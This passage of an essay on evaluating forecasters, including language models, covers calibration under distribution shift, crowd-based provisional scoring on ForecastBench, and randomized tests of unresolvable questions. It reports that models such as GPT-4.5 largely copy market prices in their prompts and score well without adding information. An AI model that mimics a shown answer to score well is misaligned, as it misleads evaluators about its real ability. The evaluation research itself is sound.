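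The problem is worse because evaluators always have to predict forwards in time, and the same researchers' small text models did worse in that direction. An evaluator can respond by holding out the most recent questions and updating the estimate as new ones resolve. Questions that cannot be checked never resolve, so the evaluator can update only the estimate from the stand-in questions.

### When accuracy falls on a line

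Another way to predict how a model will perform in a new setting is to look at how other models performed there. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar data and on data from new sources. When plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the results often fell close to a straight line. Most models did worse on the new data, but a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted the size of the drop fairly precisely.

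If this held for forecasting, an evaluator could fit the line to older models and use it to predict a new model's score. Suppose older models that score 80% on familiar questions score 70% in a new domain, and those that score 90% on familiar questions score 80% in the new domain. A new model that scores 85% on familiar questions should then score about 75% in the new domain.

Miller and colleagues found that this pattern was much weaker for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2023) showed that the relationship can reverse, so that the models with the best scores on familiar data do worst on new data. This can happen when some models score higher by relying on clues that exist only in the familiar data. A forecaster that has learned how a particular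 platform words its questions might have the same problem.

Calibration is harder to predict than accuracy because it also depends on how confidence changes. In the example, the new model would be calibrated in the new domain if its average confidence fell to 75%, but overconfident by 8 points if it fell only to 83%. The line for accuracy does not predict which will happen.

The order of models by calibration error can also change when a new domain raises every model's confidence relative to its accuracy, because the rise can offset a model's underconfidence. Suppose one model is perfectly calibrated on familiar questions and another is underconfident by 8 points. If a new domain makes both 10 points more confident relative to their accuracy, the first becomes overconfident by 10 points and the second by only 2, so their order reverses. Minderer and colleagues' image classifiers mostly kept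 their order under distortion, but Hekler and colleagues' underconfident ones became better calibrated. An evaluator should therefore record how over- or underconfident a forecaster is, and use that signed gap to predict its calibration elsewhere.

All these methods need scores from some models in the new setting. No forecaster has ever had a score on unresolvable questions, so there is no data to fit a line to.

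### Scoring before the answers arrive

An evaluator can score a forecast before the question resolves by comparing it with a crowd's forecast. Under its original rules, ForecastBench scored open market questions by squared distance from the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues updated these provisional scores every night and replaced each one with a final score when the question resolved.

A little algebra shows when this works. As before, let p be the forecast and q the true chance of the event, so that the expected final score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Suppose that the crowd's forecast, c, is right on average but varies around q with variance v. The expected provisional score is then

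E[(p − c)²] = (p − q)² + v.

Both scores contain the forecaster's error, (p − q)², plus a term that is the same for every forecaster. Provisional scores therefore rank forecasters correctly on average, as long as the crowd is unbiased. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that a quadratic score of this kind rewards honest forecasts if and only if the crowd is unbiased.

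Scores against a crowd forecast can even be less noisy than scores against outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 60%. If the evaluator scores them on the outcome, the worse forecaster wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 20% of the time. Against a crowd forecast of 75%, the better forecaster wins immediately, with a squared error of 0.0025 compared with 0.0225.

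The constant terms differ, though, so an average over mostly open questions is not comparable to one over mostly resolved questions. On events with an 80% chance, a perfect forecaster would expect a final score of 0.16, but a provisional score near zero if the crowd was also accurate.

Witkowski and colleagues tested crowd scoring on people. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, on questions opened from August 2013 onwards. Their data contained 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions, about 58 per question. They ignored the outcomes at first and scored everyone against an adjusted average of the crowd's forecasts. Averages tend to be too cautious, so they replaced the average m with

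m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 70% into 84%. They then used the real outcomes to check how well these scores predicted each person's accuracy on other questions. The crowd scores did almost as well as scores based on true outcomes, and were competitive when there were few questions to go on.

The stand-in identified the better forecasters without using any answers, but this result doesn't show whether any of them were calibrated. If the whole crowd had been overconfident in the same way, scores based on its average would not have revealed it. The researchers also knew the crowd was good, because they had chosen the adjustment using outcomes from the tournament's earlier seasons. This kind of tuning is impossible for questions that never resolve.

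### Copying the crowd

Provisional scoring fails most obviously when a forecaster copies the crowd. If the crowd gives 65% for the earlier event with an 80% chance, a forecaster who copies it gets a perfect provisional score of 0, while one who correctly says 80% gets 0.0225. Once the answer is known, the better forecaster has the better expected score, 0.16 compared with 0.1825 for the copier.

Language models do copy human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Leaving the price out of the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because models may find human forecasts through search or in their training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question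 about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets in public, since May 2023.

Copying the market price also scores well once questions resolve, because markets are accurate. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries on resolved market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Final scores reflect the copier's errors, but a copier can still outrank most forecasters who do their own work.

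The closest published evidence on whether ForecastBench's early rankings last is the Forecasting Research Institute's own analysis, which Dominus summarises. The stability of the market rankings levelled off at around 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, and about 70% of the forecasters in the top quarter were still there after 50 days. New models therefore wait 50 days before entering the main ranking. The analysis measures how rankings settle over time, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing crowd scores with real outcomes.

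Other evidence suggests that rankings may be stable partly because models consistently copy the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds. When the researchers randomly split each round's market questions in half, the models' Brier rankings on the two halves agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87. But for somebody who already knew the market price, a model's forecast improved predictions by only about 0.001 nats (natural-logarithm units), which means raising the probability given to the true outcome by about 0.1%. Human superforecasters' forecasts improved predictions by about 0.09 nats, or 9%, although this figure comes from a single round in 2024.

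A model could thus consistently score well on random halves of the questions just by staying close to the market price. That strategy would be useless on questions with no market. An evaluator who wants evidence about unresolvable questions should remove prices from the prompt, block searches for them, and check how much information each forecast adds beyond the price.

### Late answers and missing ones

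The questions in every test in this section were open when the forecasters answered them, but they were written so that they could be settled, usually by a given date, and they later were. Success on such questions shows that a split can predict performance on questions that are settled later. It cannot rule out a forecaster who does well on questions that will eventually be settled and badly on those that never will be, as in the earlier example of two worlds with identical evidence.

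Lenders face a similar problem, because a bank learns whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans but not whether the ones it rejects would have. It can find out by lending to a random sample of people it would normally reject. Suppose a model fitted on accepted applicants predicts that 15% of rejected applicants would default. The bank lends to 500 of them and 110 default, or 22%, with an interval of about 18% to 26%. The model was too optimistic, and the bank could not have learned this by waiting, because without the experiment it would not have lent to these applicants.

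The same approach could test the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, which blocks an AI system's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. Evaluators could carry out a random sample of the blocked actions in a sealed test environment and count how many cause harm. The count would be about as reliable as the environment is realistic, and would include only harms that show up during the test.

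Such experiments make some unresolvable questions resolvable, which is better than finding a stand-in for them. They work only where someone can still take the action that was not taken, which rules out most questions about alternative histories or private intentions.
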